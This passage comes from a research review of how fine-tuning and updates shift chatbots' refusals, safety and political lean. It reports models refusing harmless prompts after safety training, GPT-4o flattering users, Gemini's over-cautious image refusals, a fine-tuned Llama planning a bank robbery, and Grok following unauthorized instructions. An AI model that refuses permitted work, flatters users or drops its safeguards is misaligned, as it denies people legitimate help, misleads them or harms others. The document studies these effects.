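Whether fine-tuning made a model less safe depended heavily on the training data. Most versions used a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. Among the seven main models, all 21 versions trained this way on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, became less safe, as did 18 of the 21 trained on Dolly, another such set. Mathematics problems had this effect in only one model. Llama 3.1 8B originally refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 Alpaca examples, it began planning the robbery, but after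 the same amount of training on mathematics, it still refused.

*RefusalGuard* (2026), however, reports that Llama 3.1 8B and a small Gemma model became substantially less safe after training on the same set of mathematics problems. Different training settings or safety tests could explain the conflicting results, so it would be unwise to assume that any kind of harmless data is safe to train on.

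#### The model still recognizes harm

Cao and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuned models could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. They used probes, which are simple statistical tests on a model's internal numbers. They built each probe on the original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. Using the internal numbers from the end of the user's request, the probes separated harmful requests from harmless ones almost perfectly in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 91.7% of the harmful requests.

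The difference appeared slightly later, at the last point before the model begins its answer. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests was typically 38% of its original size in versions that had become less safe, compared with 87% in the other versions. The less safe models could apparently still tell the two kinds of request apart but had become less likely to act on the distinction. This is strong evidence that they had not simply forgotten it, although a probe can show only that the information is present, not how the model uses it.

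#### Two runs of the same training

Cao and colleagues also measured the kind of variation between training runs that OpenAI described in 2023. They trained each combination of model and data three times, changing only the random starting settings. Harmful compliance typically varied by 5 points among the three runs, and by as much as 26. In four of the 40 combinations, some runs crossed the 10-point threshold and others didn't.

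The effects are probably smaller in the main chatbots, because companies include safety examples in their training and test the result. Cao and colleagues studied a service that fine-tunes a finished model on a customer's data, with no safety examples added. Even so, updating a chatbot to write better code could unintentionally change its refusals, and a second run of the same update could change them by a different amount.

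### Refusal training that spreads

Training can also make a model refuse too much. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to teach Qwen3-8B, a small model, to refuse requests for political manipulation and propaganda while still answering ordinary political questions.

In the version that gave the fewest harmful answers, training on examples of refusals worked well for the intended requests but had a severe side effect.

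| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Refused requests for political persuasion | 9.47% | 84.75% |
| Gave unsafe answers on three general safety tests | 26.26% | 0.14% |
| Refused safe prompts that sound dangerous | 2.00% | 74.00% |

The last row comes from XSTest, which has 250 safe prompts containing words or subjects associated with harm. The model refused five of them before the training and 185 after it. The general safety results in the first two rows improved so much partly because the model had begun refusing most prompts that sounded risky, even safe ones. Those two rows alone therefore overstate the training's success.

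Adding harmless examples reduced unnecessary refusals. In a separate comparison, López-Ávila and colleagues replaced another model's helpful answers with Qwen's own, and refusals on XSTest fell from 15.2% to 5.2%. They also trained on pairs they had created of similar political requests, one harmful and one harmless. This reduced refusals of new harmless requests from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusals of the harmful ones fell only from 91.88% to 87.72%.

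These figures come from a single small model, and the training sets differed in more than one way, so it is uncertain how much each kind of example helped. But the spread of refusals is large enough to be convincing. It could explain why GPT-4 refused to answer most poll questions in June 2023, though there is no evidence that OpenAI trained it this way.

Google has acknowledged a similar problem in a public product. In February 2024 it stopped Gemini from generating images of people, three weeks after introducing the feature. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, wrote for the company that Gemini had become "way more cautious than we intended" and was refusing some harmless prompts. A second fault arose because Google had trained Gemini to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where that was plainly wrong, such as those about a particular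 historical setting.

Extra refusals don't always come from training. In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates for the same biology research prompts differed by as much as 94.5 percentage points among 18 leading models, and the high rates were concentrated in Anthropic's service. Nearly all of Anthropic's strict refusals had the same stated reason. *RefusalBench* interprets this as a sign that the refusals came from the way the company provides access to its models rather than from the models' weights. The evidence is only suggestive, because a model could also learn during training to repeat one standard reason.

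### Political shifts that nobody asked for

A company that trains a chatbot to be accurate can also give it a political lean. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score answers during reinforcement learning. They first tested three existing reward models trained on human preferences, and all three gave higher scores to left-wing statements than to right-wing ones.

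The researchers then trained their own reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used three sizes of a small open model and four sets of facts, covering science, Wikipedia entries, common misconceptions and everyday knowledge. They tested for political bias with 13,855 pairs of statements written by GPT-3.5, each pairing a left-wing and a right-wing statement on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-wing statements scored higher on average. The lean was usually stronger in the larger models.

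Neither political content in the training data nor superficial wording fully explained the lean. Political content made up about 2% of one set of facts and less than 1% of the others, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-wing statements shared superficial features, such as frequent use of words like "not". A simple program that used only short runs of words showed a matching lean on the everyday facts, but not on the other three sets.

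The result doesn't mean that left-wing opinions are truer. The lean varied by topic, with right-wing statements scoring higher on taxes and the death penalty. Many statements were also about values, which facts alone can't settle, and GPT-3.5 may have written more convincing statements for one side. A reward model's scores are only one influence on a finished chatbot, so the study shows a possible source of bias but doesn't measure how much of it reaches users.

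#### Where the lean begins

Later studies disagree about whether the lean exists before post-training. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found that the training data of the open models they examined leaned left, and that most models' stances matched the data even before post-training. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) also traces reward models' biases to pretraining. But Faulborn and colleagues found that models scored close to zero before post-training and moved left only afterwards, and Santurkar and colleagues reported in 2023 that models without post-training started further right.

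Faulborn and colleagues' scoring method may explain part of the conflict. Models without post-training often fail to follow instructions, and random answers average zero on this scale. A score near zero may therefore hide a lean that appears only after the model is trained to answer properly.

#### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of new training can also shift a model's politics on subjects the training data never mentions. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. The answers used academic language, named no parties and passed OpenAI's checks for fine-tuning data. The model moved in the same political direction as the answers on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. Even a set of answers about country music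 shifted its politics. Its accuracy on mathematics problems changed by no more than one percentage point.

Some of the effect may have been a general loss of restraint. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 for extreme content on prompts that invited far-right views and 0.11 on prompts that invited far-left ones. Training on right-leaning economics raised those scores to 0.28 and 0.31. If the training had only made the model more right-wing, its score on the far-left prompts should not have risen by about as much.

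In a smaller experiment, the change had no clear political direction. For *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one version of a Qwen model to name favorite sports teams from the American South and another to name teams from coastal states. Terry expected the first to become more conservative and the second more liberal. Instead, both changed in similar ways, becoming more supportive of gun rights and abortion. The models' explanations were often confused. Terry suggests that they may mainly have learned to express opinions, since the original model usually said it had none.

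*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (2025) also found that fine-tuning changed Political Compass scores whether or not the data were political. Only Graham's training answers produced a shift in a clear direction, possibly because they set out a consistent view, while Terry's were only the names of teams. In both cases a political questionnaire would have recorded a shift that the training data gave no reason to expect.

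### The main cases by cause

The table sorts the main changes by the best evidence available.

| Change | Cause | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 gave partial answers where earlier models refused (August 2025) | Intended and announced | OpenAI published the training method and its purpose |
| Llama 4 refused fewer debated political requests (April 2025) | Intended and announced | Meta stated the aim and its own refusal rates |
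| ChatGPT handled signs of distress differently (October 2025) | Intended and announced afterwards | OpenAI described the update about three weeks later |
| Many of Grok's answers moved right (July 2025) | Intended and announced | Musk promised changes; xAI published instructions that fit them |
| grok-4-fast refused far fewer requests | Intended but unannounced | xAI told SpeechMap about the new system prompt only after a poor result |
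| Grok stopped naming Musk and Trump as sources of misinformation (February 2025) | Intended by an employee, unannounced | xAI confirmed the instruction and withdrew it |
| Grok brought up "white genocide" in unrelated replies (May 2025) | Intended by an employee, unannounced | xAI confirmed an unauthorized instruction and restored the old prompt |
| GPT-4o flattered users (April 2025) | Acknowledged side effect | OpenAI restored the old version and explained the training |
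| Gemini refused harmless image requests (February 2024) | Acknowledged side effect | Google said it had become more cautious than intended |
| Grok praised Hitler (July 2025) | Acknowledged side effect | xAI blamed three instructions after running its own tests |
| GPT-4 stopped answering most poll questions (June 2023) | Unexplained | OpenAI said it was working on refusals, but not why this happened |
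| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 moved right between versions | Unexplained | No company account; the training data are secret |
| Newer models dropped most medical disclaimers (2022–2025) | Unexplained | A clear decline, but no stated reason |
| GPT-4.1 refused more articles on Israel and abortion (August and September 2025) | Unexplained | Only the timing suggests a policy |
| Claude Opus 5 gave more neutral scores on five days (September 2026) | Unexplained | The published system prompt had not changed |

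Five of the 15 cases involve Grok, and all five are at least partly explained. Grok's changes are easier to trace, so its share of the cases doesn't show that xAI steers its chatbot more than other companies do.

All three acknowledged side effects were also embarrassing and quickly became public, which gave the company a strong reason to explain them. A slow loss of medical disclaimers puts much less pressure on a company to explain it, so the unexplained changes probably include many side effects that no company has had to admit.

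### Choice or by-product

Metaxa and Engler argue that language models' political answers are "neither accidental nor unconnected from the normative perspectives of their developers". They point out that Anthropic and OpenAI state different goals, while Meta wants its models to explain both sides of a dispute. Google temporarily restricted what Gemini would say about the 2024 elections in the United States and India. Companies also control the training data, the system prompt and how the product presents its sources.

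The view that companies intended these changes explains sudden shifts in a stated direction well, such as the fall in grok-4-fast's refusals after a new system prompt. It also fits lasting differences between companies. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusals of harmless prompts stayed fairly similar across generations of the same model family. Llama's rate rose from 6.62% to 8.61% between Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, while Qwen's stayed low. The study concludes that the aims of post-training matter more than model size. But a company could also produce this stability by reusing old training data, without choosing it again each time.

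Companies' choices explain the shared left lean less well. Companies with different stated goals have released models that lean left on questionnaires, and even Truth Social's search service did. Companies' choices also don't explain the GPT-4o update, since OpenAI's own rules discouraged the effect it had. Metaxa and Engler partly allow for such cases when they write that companies make these choices "intentionally or not", but an unintended choice is hard to distinguish from a side effect. They also acknowledge that monitoring data can't prove what caused a change.

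The opposing view is that much of the change is a by-product of training for other purposes. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that training a model to be helpful, honest and harmless will inevitably make it lean left. The results on training data and truthfulness partly support this argument and explain why competing companies' models have similar leanings.

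But a pressure that acts on every version can't by itself explain drift, such as Grok's move to the right on some subjects in July 2025. It also can't explain why refusals move in different directions at different companies. In *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often than their predecessors, while a newer Qwen model refused slightly more.

The experiments suggest a weaker version of the by-product view that fits drift better. Each update brings new examples and rewards, which can shift a model's refusals or politics in a direction that depends on the details. Models would then change unevenly from one release to the next, as several of the questionnaire studies found. But this view can explain almost any result after the fact, and testing it would require the company to repeat the training with some of these examples or rewards removed.

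A company can also accept a change it didn't intend. OpenAI didn't intend to make GPT-4o flatter people, but it released the update even though some of its testers had noticed that something was wrong. The company now tests for sycophancy before each release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic measure political bias in their models. If a company sees a change in one of these measures and releases the model anyway, it has accepted the change, even if it began as a side effect.
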